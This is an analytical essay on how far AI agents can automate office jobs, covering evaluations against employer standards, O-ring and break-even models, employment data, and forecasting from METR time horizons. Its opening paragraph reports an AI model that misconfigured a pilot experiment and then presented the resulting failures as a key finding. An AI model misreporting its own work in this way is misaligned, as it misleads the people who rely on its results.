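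The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every output would have needed revision or been unacceptable if a person had submitted it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's simple style but crammed so much into one graphic that it was hard to read. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

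Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. The 65% score therefore covers only tasks that Epoch still gives to people. If the testers keep removing tasks that agents have mastered, the score could stay well below 100% while agents take over more of the staff's work.

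In a rerun of the test that Epoch AI published on November 17, Hong found that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaders on Epoch's index of general AI capability, fell short of the standard for employees. The test is strict in one respect, since the models could not ask a colleague what the graphic was for, as a new employee could. But it also omits much of an employee's work, such as deciding which research to do.

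An agent can score 65% and still produce almost no usable work, because an employer needs nearly all the criteria met at once. The chances of meeting each criterion multiply, much as they do over the steps of a long task. With 20 independent criteria, an agent that meets each one 90% of the time meets all of them only 12% of the time, while one that meets each 97% of the time meets them all 54% of the time. An agent can therefore improve for a long time before an employer can use its work unchanged, and then become useful quite suddenly.

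Tax work is similar. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files in all. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% of the time, though it had scored 61.8% on APEX-Accounting. The tasks differ, so the threshold may explain only part of that gap, but a firm signing a tax return would care more about the lower figure.

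### How one weak task holds back a job

A job combines several tasks, and an employer may be able to hand over some but not others. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how a firm assigns a single task to a person or an agent, based on cost and risk. It deliberately leaves out how firms build jobs from tasks. The tasks in a job affect one another. For example, a well-written budget report is worth little if its figures are wrong. An agent that does four-fifths of an analyst's work may therefore be worth less than four-fifths of an analyst.

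Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 captures this kind of dependence. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simple version, the value of a piece of work is

value = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *V* is its value if everyone does everything perfectly, and each *q* is the quality of one task on a scale from 0 to 1. If any task scores zero, the whole work is worth nothing.

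Suppose the analyst's job is to gather records, calculate, draft, question department heads, and decide what the finance director needs to know. If the scores multiply, an agent that scores 0.95 on each of the first four tasks and 0.5 on the last produces 0.95⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 41% of the full value. Perfecting the first four would raise this only to 50%, while raising the last score to 0.95 would bring it to 77%.

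The same formula explains why automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, also draws this point from Kremer's model. If the first four tasks each have a quality of 0.8, raising the quality of the last by 0.1 adds 4% of the full value. If an agent raises those four to 0.95, the same improvement adds 8%. An analyst with good judgement is then worth twice as much to the firm, at least on this measure.

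Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. For example, an analyst might divide 40 hours equally between four tasks and do each with a quality of 0.8, which yields 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the full value. If an agent takes over two of the tasks at a quality of 0.75, the analyst has 20 hours for each of the other two and might raise their quality to 0.9. This yields 0.75² × 0.9² ≈ 46%, so the firm gains even though the agent is worse than the analyst at both of its tasks. A firm that compared them task by task would have rejected the agent.

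A firm can also benefit from automating two tasks together when neither is worth automating alone. For example, if a job is worth $1,000 when done perfectly and consists of two tasks, each done at a quality of 0.8, it is worth $640 (0.8 × 0.8 × $1,000). A tool that perfects one task adds $160, and a second tool that perfects the other then adds $200. If each tool costs $170, buying one loses $10, but buying both gains $20. In such cases, a small improvement in an agent or a small fall in its price can lead a firm to automate several tasks at once after a long period of automating none.

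Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their job, and that common measures of exposure to AI overstate how many workers it will displace. Researchers usually build these measures from lists of the tasks in each occupation. As GovAI's *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* explains, experts judge whether AI could affect each task, or write rules for classifying the tasks. Adding up the exposed tasks doesn't account for the possibility that the value of all the other tasks depends on one unexposed task.

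The multiplication is too strict for some jobs. An ugly table doesn't ruin a budget report the way a wrong total does, and a firm can often fix the table later. The multiplication applies best where a fault in one part spoils the others and nobody catches it in time.

It can also be hard to tell which task will hold an agent back until the agent has learned the others. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If Claude became better at writing those questions, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the interview. Such gaps can be large in AI research. Agents can already write research software, build datasets and improve a model on a fixed measure. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether they could discover a training method comparable to a recent one invented by people. The best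 attempt achieved only 15% of the human-invented method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

The newest models sometimes fail to notice problems that they can easily fix. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the resulting website would have taken people months to make, and that he found no major errors in it. However, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. Fable also interpreted the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

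Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need only 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product, but he suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt.

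### Firms can reorganise the work

The argument that bottlenecks protect workers is weaker when the tasks an agent can't do take only a few hours a week, because a firm can combine those hours into fewer jobs. Suppose five analysts each spend 32 hours a week on tasks an agent can do and eight on tasks it can't. That leaves 40 hours of work, and checking the agent's output might add four hours per analyst, or 20 in total. Two people could do all of this, so the firm would need three fewer analysts even though the agent can't do any one analyst's whole job.

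The firm would keep more of its analysts if cheaper analysis led managers to ask for more of it, or if the remaining tasks benefited enough from extra time, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model. It would also keep more if an analyst who understands one department couldn't easily learn about four others. An agent's saved notes could make that learning easier even if the agent did none of the analysis. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that AI can lead firms to redraw jobs just by reducing the information lost when work passes between people.

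Firms can also change the order of the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. In the monthly report, an agent might save 20 minutes on each of three steps, while the analyst needs 15 minutes to check the work each time it comes back. If human steps separate the three, the analyst saves 60 − 45 = 15 minutes. If the agent can do all three in a row, the analyst checks once and saves 60 − 15 = 45 minutes. To make this possible, the firm might have the analyst phone the department heads before the agent starts, instead of halfway through.

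In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, better AI can bring little benefit until it is good enough to handle a longer chain of steps. The pattern of AI use fits this model, since Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring steps. A simpler explanation is that neighbouring steps often use the same software and similar skills, so an agent that can do one can probably do the next.

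Gans describes a reorganisation in which the most expert job survives because its tasks belong together, while the firm eliminates the role of the junior worker who used to do the automated task. In a finance department, the senior analyst might keep her post while the assistant who cleans the ledgers loses his. Counting jobs also misses changes in pay. Gans's EIG article *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that when automation makes expertise less scarce, employment in an occupation can rise while wages fall.

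### When is it worth trying the agent first?

A firm can also use an agent without changing anyone's job, by giving it each project first and paying a person only if it fails. Let *h* be the cost of having a person do the project, *c* the cost of the agent's attempt, *r* the cost of reviewing it, and *p* the agent's chance of success. If a person has to redo every failure from scratch, trying the agent first costs *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average. That is less than *h* if

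*p* > (*c* + *r*) / *h*.

Projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth about $600 on average, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If the agent spends the full $150 and review is free, it has to succeed at least 25% of the time to break even. If review costs $50, that rate rises to 33%. The next table shows the most a firm could spend on an attempt and its review at different success rates and still break even. The first three success rates are the Center for AI Safety's results from July 2026, and the last is Anthropic's from November.

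| Model | Projects completed (%) | Break-even spending per project, including review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | $248 |

If every attempt had cost as much as the test allowed, Fable 5 would have lost money, and Opus 4.8, with its $50 limit, would have broken even only if review were free. But few projects were meant to reach these limits, so the average attempt probably cost less. Fable 5.2 would save money even at $150 per attempt and $50 per review. The firm would save $248 per project on human work and spend $200 on the agent and the reviewer, for a net saving of $48, or 8%.

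The effect on people would be larger than the effect on costs. At the index's average pay of about $21 an hour, $50 pays for nearly two and a half hours of review. People would still do 59% of the projects and review all of them, so their total hours would fall by about a third. Nine freelancers would have enough work for only six, even though the agent failed most of the projects.

Errors that the reviewer misses could easily cancel the saving. If the reviewer accepts a share *f* of the bad work, and each such mistake costs *D* more than redoing the project would have, the condition becomes

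*p* > (*c* + *r* + *fD*) / (*h* + *fD*).

If the attempt and review still cost $200, but the reviewer misses one bad project in ten and each miss does $2,000 of damage, the break-even rate rises from 33% to 50%. Fable 5.2 would then no longer be worth using on every project. Skipping review wouldn't help, because the firm would accept all the bad work. The 25% figure is realistic only if failures are obvious, such as a file that doesn't open.

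Useful failures lower the break-even rate. If a person can reuse parts of a failed attempt and save $100, the rate at $200 per attempt and review falls from 33% to 20%. Many employers may use agents this way now. Epoch's agents never met its standard, but a draft that meets 65% of the criteria could still save a researcher some time. Ho's experience with the newsletter article shows that a draft can also save no time.

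Firms can do better by choosing which projects to give the agent. If Fable 5.2 succeeded on 70% of one half of the projects and about 13% of the other half, its overall average would be the same. At $200 for each attempt and its review, using it on every project would save $48 per project. Using it only on the easier half would save $220 on each of those, or $110 averaged over all projects. Even Fable 5 could have been worth using in July on a few kinds of work, such as simple data visualisations, if the firm knew in advance which ones it did well.

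Whether an agent saves money also depends on the price of the project. The median project in the index cost only $200, so if each attempt and its review cost $200, even a perfect agent would save nothing on it. On a $2,000 project, a 10% success rate would be enough to break even, unless the attempt cost more. Since the July models did no worse on longer projects, a firm might save more by trying agents on its expensive projects than by starting with small, easy ones, provided it can catch the mistakes.

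For the same reason, breaking even depends on which projects the agent completes as well as how many. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. If Fable 5.2's successes were skewed as much towards cheap projects, they would save an average of about $119 per project attempted, less than the $150 an attempt could cost. Six projects are far too few to establish a pattern, but a firm should still weight its own trial results by price.

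### What employment data can show so far

If agents were replacing many workers, employment should eventually fall in the occupations whose work they can do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment using payroll data from 25,000 American firms, with 4.6 million workers in the sample in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Since then, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed fifth.

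The difference is much larger for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over the nearly three and a half years to April 2026, those rates add up to a gap of about 18%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose earlier work the Stanford project extends, reported a similar gap of 19% in August 2026. Employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and customer service workers, while it has grown among young home health aides.

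This pattern fits Gans's case of a firm that keeps its experts and eliminates the junior role. The Stanford review cites further support from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms also increasingly left AI-exposed tasks out of their junior job ads.

Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the drop in junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the gap remained after they accounted for remote work and interest rates. Studies by the Budget Lab at Yale found little or no relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

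Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Firms may be adjusting by not filling junior posts, which would take years to show up in total employment. The news site Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

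Even if AI caused the whole American gap, agents probably caused only part of it. The Stanford data start with the release of a chatbot and end in April 2026, when the best published result on the Remote Labor Index was still 4.17%. Fable 5's results did not come out until July, and always-on agents did not go on sale until September. Programmers had capable agents earlier than most other workers, so agents may explain some of the later decline among young developers. However, the data can't separate the effect of agents from that of chatbots.

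The exposure measure can't separate them either, because it rates what AI could do in an occupation, not what software a firm uses. A bank whose staff paste questions into a chatbot gets the same score as one whose agents read the ledger and send the invoices. The Stanford researchers come somewhat closer by distinguishing between delegating whole tasks to AI and working together with it. Young people's employment has done worse in occupations where users tend to delegate, and shows no clear relationship with how often users work together with the AI. But this distinction doesn't separate chatbots from agents, since a person can delegate a translation to a chatbot in one message or work closely with an agent all day.

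The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data for all five years, so it misses new companies that rely on agents from the start and never hire a junior analyst. Payroll records also generally leave out freelancers, whose work the Remote Labor Index measures. A client can stop hiring freelancers without cutting a job on its own payroll.

To isolate the effect of agents, researchers would need to know when each firm gave agents access to its files and accounts, and for which tasks. They could then compare hiring, hours and pay in similar departments that received agents at different times. A company that introduces agents one office at a time could provide unusually good evidence, especially if it chose the order at random and recorded the hours its staff spent checking the agents' work.

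## How should forecasts of automation treat the harness?

Employment data will take years to show what agents do to jobs, so most forecasts of automation start by projecting how fast test scores will rise. Each score measures a model in a particular harness. A forecaster has to decide whether better harnesses are a separate source of progress or already part of the trend in scores, and that choice can move a predicted date by a month to more than a year.

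### The drop-in remote worker

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argued that chatbots were much less useful than their underlying ability allowed. GPT-4 had to answer without first reasoning through the problem, could barely use a computer, and had no information about the firm it was working for. He called removing such handicaps "unhobbling", and counted it as a source of progress alongside larger training runs and better algorithms. On the coding test SWE-bench, for example, GPT-4 solved about 2% of problems by itself and 14% to 23% in Devin, an early coding agent.

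Aschenbrenner expected three changes to turn the chatbot into something like a colleague. Models would read a company's documents and messages, as a new employee does in the first month. They would also learn to work on one problem for the equivalent of weeks, and they would use an ordinary computer with email, video calls and office software. He expected a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027, which a firm could take on like a new hire and leave alone with a large project. He thought the economic effect might come suddenly, because firms would still be rebuilding their workflows around weaker models when an agent that needed no such preparation arrived.

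Developers have since built versions of all three. Reasoning models think at length, and always-on agents such as dots have their own computers and read a firm's apps. These systems still fall well short of the description. Fable 5.1 finished only 41.7% of the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and in November 2026 no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Firms also still have to do preparatory work, since procedures written by people raised success rates on *SkillsBench* by an average of 17 points. Aschenbrenner's date is a year away, so he could still be right.

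He was probably too optimistic about what longer thinking would achieve. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 in a 40-hour week. At that rate, the 8 million tokens METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 equal about 33 weeks of thought, but the model had only an even chance of completing tasks that take people about five hours. The comparison is rough, because much of the 8 million may have been text the model read rather than its own reasoning. But quadrupling the token limit barely helped, so lack of thinking time was not the main obstacle.

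### Harness gains as training compute

A year earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had looked for a common unit for such improvements. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. So they asked how much more computing a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. Calculating it takes four steps:

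1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
2. Add the tool or harness and measure the new score.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the new score without the addition.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Toolformer, an early tool-using model from Meta, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Its gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. Its tools made no significant difference on translation, so the gain there was 1. A harness called LATS, which explores many possible sequences of actions, let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 on coding problems. Davidson and colleagues put that gain above 10, but LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold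 increase in training compute would.

These figures don't measure general progress, because more training compute improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique looks best. And where extra training barely raises a score, even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of training. For one combination of better training data and majority voting, a simple extrapolation gave a 1.2-million-fold gain on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues considered estimates of that kind implausible. They also suspected that combining several techniques achieves less than the product of their separate gains.

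The method often can't be applied to office agents. A bare model can't open the invoice in the monthly report, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can, which means *C*′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing two agents instead.

Some of the gains on their list are now built into the models. In 2023, asking a model to reason step by step counted as an enhancement, and on several tests it was equivalent to about nine times the training compute. Reasoning models now do this without being asked, so multiplying a current model's compute by nine to allow for it would count the same improvement twice.

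### Does the next model catch up?

A forecaster could reasonably ignore harness gains if the next model usually matched them. The SWE-bench scores that Guo and colleagues collected support this view. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one harness raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, and replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 in another raised it from 52.8% to 76.8%. Switching harnesses while keeping the same model, either Opus 4 or Opus 4.5, changed the score by about 4 points.

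*Post-training* is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that practice at coding during this stage teaches a model to choose what to try next, recover from a failed step and recognise a good enough result, all of which the harness used to handle. In experiments on machine-learning engineering, adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding agent brought little benefit and often lowered the score. Gai and colleagues likewise found that larger models could take over more of what a harness does.

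A newer model can quickly achieve, without tools, much of the improvement that tools gave an older one. On the chart-reading test Chartography, Fable 5.2 without tools closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between Fable 5.1's scores with and without tools two months earlier.

Some gains from the harness persist as models improve. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two nearly identical versions of an agent built on Codex, one of which had an extra stop-and-report procedure in its prompt. The procedure raised average scores in all four setups on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test, but made little difference to command-line work. Supplied procedures still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had the information and tools to devise similar ones itself. The agent with the extra procedure also used more tokens, and it isn't clear how much of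 the benefit came from the extra computing. Access to a firm's current records should also remain useful however good models become.

### The dispute over unused ability

Forecasts also depend on how much today's models could do with software that nobody has written yet. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this unused capability, or overhang, is large and that people consistently underestimate it. When OpenAI released GPT-3, most of its now familiar abilities were unknown. Companies move on to the next model before they have explored the current one, so in three years people will probably know how to get much more out of today's models, even if nobody can give an example now.

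Several replies disputed this. One commenter thought that reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the easily accessible ability on the kinds of task companies train for. As a rough upper limit for other tasks, he suggested assuming that with enough effort a model could do messy work as well as the work it was trained on. He thought that spending far more on computing might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but at a price few would pay. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% in a fuller setup. He added that METR had gained less from improving its own harnesses than it would have from waiting six months for better training.

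Commenters also disagreed about agents that run simulated shops. One blamed their errors on a lack of engineering, since Claude Code makes fewer such errors and Anthropic has put far more work into it. Another replied that models may be worse at using a screen than at writing code, in which case a better harness would not fix much.

The most useful suggestion in the exchange was to ask whether last year's best model could match today's best with the best possible harness. The answer seems to be no on the Remote Labor Index, where Claude Opus 4.5, even with extra time and software, completed less than a tenth as many projects as Fable 5.2 did a year later. The answer can be yes for narrow, repetitive work, since a custom harness brought the small model Gemma 4 26B fairly close to a much stronger one on seven business tasks.

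Forecasts of automation should include the gain from a custom harness and subtract the cost of getting it, because a firm will use the harness if it costs less than the labour it saves. One sceptic objected that task-specific help of this kind shouldn't count, because people supply part of the intelligence. That is a fair point about what the model can do, but it matters less for forecasts of automation.

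### How METR measures time horizons

Many forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task, *t*, is the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow ones). The researchers then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

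chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length *t* at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that agents reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than *h*. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and an agent has a 12% chance of success on a task ten times as long as *h*.

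The horizons doubled about every seven months across models released from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks in January and found a similar doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The newest horizons are the least certain. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

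In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

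A time horizon describes a model in a harness, not a bare model. Before the main test, METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a suitable harness, such as ReAct, Triframe, or a commercial product like Claude Code or Codex. It found no clear advantage for the commercial products, so a better general harness would probably not have changed its trend much. But the tasks are self-contained, so the results don't measure what an agent would gain from a firm's own tools and records.

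The human times have a similar limitation, because the people METR hired were also new to the work. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A five-hour horizon may therefore correspond to less than an hour of an experienced employee's work. Saved notes and procedures could help an agent close that gap, as they would help a new analyst.

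### Turning a better harness into months

Suppose the horizon is now *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months. After *T* months it will be *h*₀ × 2^(*T*/*D*), so it will reach a target *H* after

*T* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀).

If a better harness multiplies the horizon by *f*, the starting point becomes *f* × *h*₀, and the target arrives earlier by

*D* × log₂(*f*).

The formula does not depend on the milestone, so a harness that doubles the horizon brings every milestone forward by one doubling time, whether it is a day's work or a year's. The table gives the shift in months for METR's doubling times.

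| Harness multiplies the horizon by | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days (since 2023) | Every 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 5.8 |

The faster models improve, the less time they take to match the gain from a given harness. The claim that the next model will soon catch up relies on this reasoning.

Most studies report harness effects in percentage points, but METR's curve can convert these into changes in time horizon. With the curve's slope, β, at 0.86, a harness that raises success from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length multiplies the horizon by about 1.6. That equals almost five months of progress at the old doubling time and two at the newest. Li and colleagues found that the harness raised Claude Opus 5's success on hard command-line tasks from 30% to 57%, which would correspond to a factor of 3.7,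 or 5 to 13 months depending on the doubling time. These conversions assume that success falls with task length as steeply on other tests as on METR's, and they make no sense for the Remote Labor Index, where longer projects were not harder.

Errors in the horizons can be as large as the effect of the harness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters concerned about a harness factor of 1.3 should be at least as concerned about errors in the human completion times.

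### When a harness changes the slope

The formula treats *f* as constant. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, a constant gain moves the whole line up and leaves its slope alone. If harnesses keep improving relative to the models inside them, the line also gets steeper. When *f* itself doubles every *G* months, the combined doubling time *D*′ follows from

1/*D*′ = 1/*D* + 1/*G*.

With *D* = 7 and *G* = 24, the horizon doubles every 5.4 months. It reaches a target five doublings away in 27 months instead of 35, and one ten doublings away in 54 months instead of 70. A constant factor of two would bring both dates forward by seven months. Whether the gain is growing therefore matters most for distant forecasts.

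The gain from a harness can also shrink. If stronger models need less help, scores in a simple loop will rise faster than scores in a full harness until the two meet. The narrowing spread on SWE-bench suggests that this is happening with general coding harnesses. The gain from tools that agents build for themselves may be growing, because newer models are generally better at redesigning a harness. Forecasters could reasonably give a general harness a constant or shrinking factor and test whether the factor for custom tools is growing.

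A one-time improvement can look like a lasting change in the growth rate while people are still adopting it. Suppose better harnesses multiply horizons by four over one year and then stop improving. If models alone double the horizon every seven months, the measured doubling time for that year will be 3.2 months, and then it will return to seven. Anyone who extrapolates from that year will predict far too much growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly argues that horizons have grown faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing the share of computing they used for reinforcement learning, and that growth will slow once that share is large. METR's November update still found exponential growth, but growth can be exponential at either the old rate or the new one.

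### Mistakes in using the scores

Forecasters can easily count progress in harnesses twice. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to better use of tools and better recovery from errors. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of the 31 failed runs they examined, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. The trend already includes these improvements, along with any that METR made to its harnesses. If better harnesses contribute half a doubling a year to the trend, and a forecaster adds another half for "unhobbling", the predicted horizon will be 2.8 times too long after three years.

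Comparing scores from different setups causes a similar error. Suppose a model's horizon grows fourfold in a year, and the testers also introduce a harness that multiplies it by 1.5. The measured growth is then sixfold, and projecting it two years ahead gives a 36-fold increase instead of the correct 16-fold. A trend line through the best Remote Labor Index scores from February and July 2026 has the same problem, because the testers rebuilt almost the whole setup in between.

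Rerunning older models in the new setup avoids the problem. METR did this for 14 models when it changed its tasks and testing software in January. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the models were mostly the same. To isolate the software's effect, METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, which gives some idea of how much a result can change when the model and tasks stay fixed.

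Forecasters can also mistake a weak setup for a limit on the model. Anyone who judged GPT-4 by its 2% on SWE-bench would have been badly surprised by Devin. The first results on the Remote Labor Index, from agents with little time and software, could also have misled people. A low score shows that one model failed in one harness, so before treating it as a ceiling, a forecaster should check whether the agent had the time, files and software a person would need for the job.

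### What forecasters expect

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their original trend to predict that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Forecasts for a much broader milestone are much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. They answered in April and May, before Fable 5 appeared.

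The milestone is about performance in an occupation, so an AI could reach it with any combination of model, tools and memory. Both medians should therefore already include the progress in harnesses that the panel expected, and adding a further allowance would count that progress twice.

The harness also can't explain why the two kinds of forecast are about 20 years apart. Even a tenfold gain from the harness would move a time-horizon forecast by less than two years at the old doubling time. The milestones differ greatly, since one is for AI to complete software tasks half the time and the other is for it to beat strong professionals at every kind of desk work. Much also depends on how far progress on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work.

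Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons carry over badly to real work. He compared extrapolations of them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 to 35 months of progress, far more than most harness gains. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which infers METR horizons for newer models from a general index of AI capability. Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, forecasts for real work will need a slower growth rate as well as a lower starting point.

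Other forecasters now expect automation sooner. METR reported in November that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Tom Davidson, who led the work on compute-equivalent gains, responded in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects the full automation of AI research considerably sooner. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing for experiments could hold it back. His forecast is about AI research, an unusual occupation because the employers build the agents themselves, know the work thoroughly and can pay for extensive custom tooling. An accounting firm lacks that combination of advantages, so his dates may not apply to its work.

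### How many agents could run

Even an agent that can do a job replaces few people if there aren't enough chips to run it. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips suit the work better. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026) estimated that this capacity, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

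If each agent used the same amount of computing as before, 4.6 times as many could run after a year. An elaborate harness that doubles the tokens per task cancels more than five months of that growth. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, and capacity would have to grow at the recent rate for almost two and a half years to make up the difference.

Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates how investment in AI affects the economy, includes this trade-off. It multiplies the computing that the available chips can perform by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute", which developers divide between training AI systems and running them. Extra computing while a system runs can partly replace a larger training run. If a task needs a training run *k* times larger than today's, the current system can do it with *k*^*m* times the normal amount of computing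 while it runs, where *m* depends on how well this extra computing substitutes for training. With *k* = 10 and *m* = 2, running the task takes 100 times as much computing as it will once training runs are 10 times larger.

A harness with critics, retries and parallel attempts fits this description. It can make an agent good enough for a job before the model could manage alone, but the agent may at first be too expensive to use widely. If such a harness doubled both the horizon and the tokens per task, the ability would arrive three to seven months sooner, but the same chips could run only half as many agents. A firm with a few valuable projects might be willing to pay for that. A forecast of how many workers agents will replace has to include the cost of running them as well as the gain in ability.
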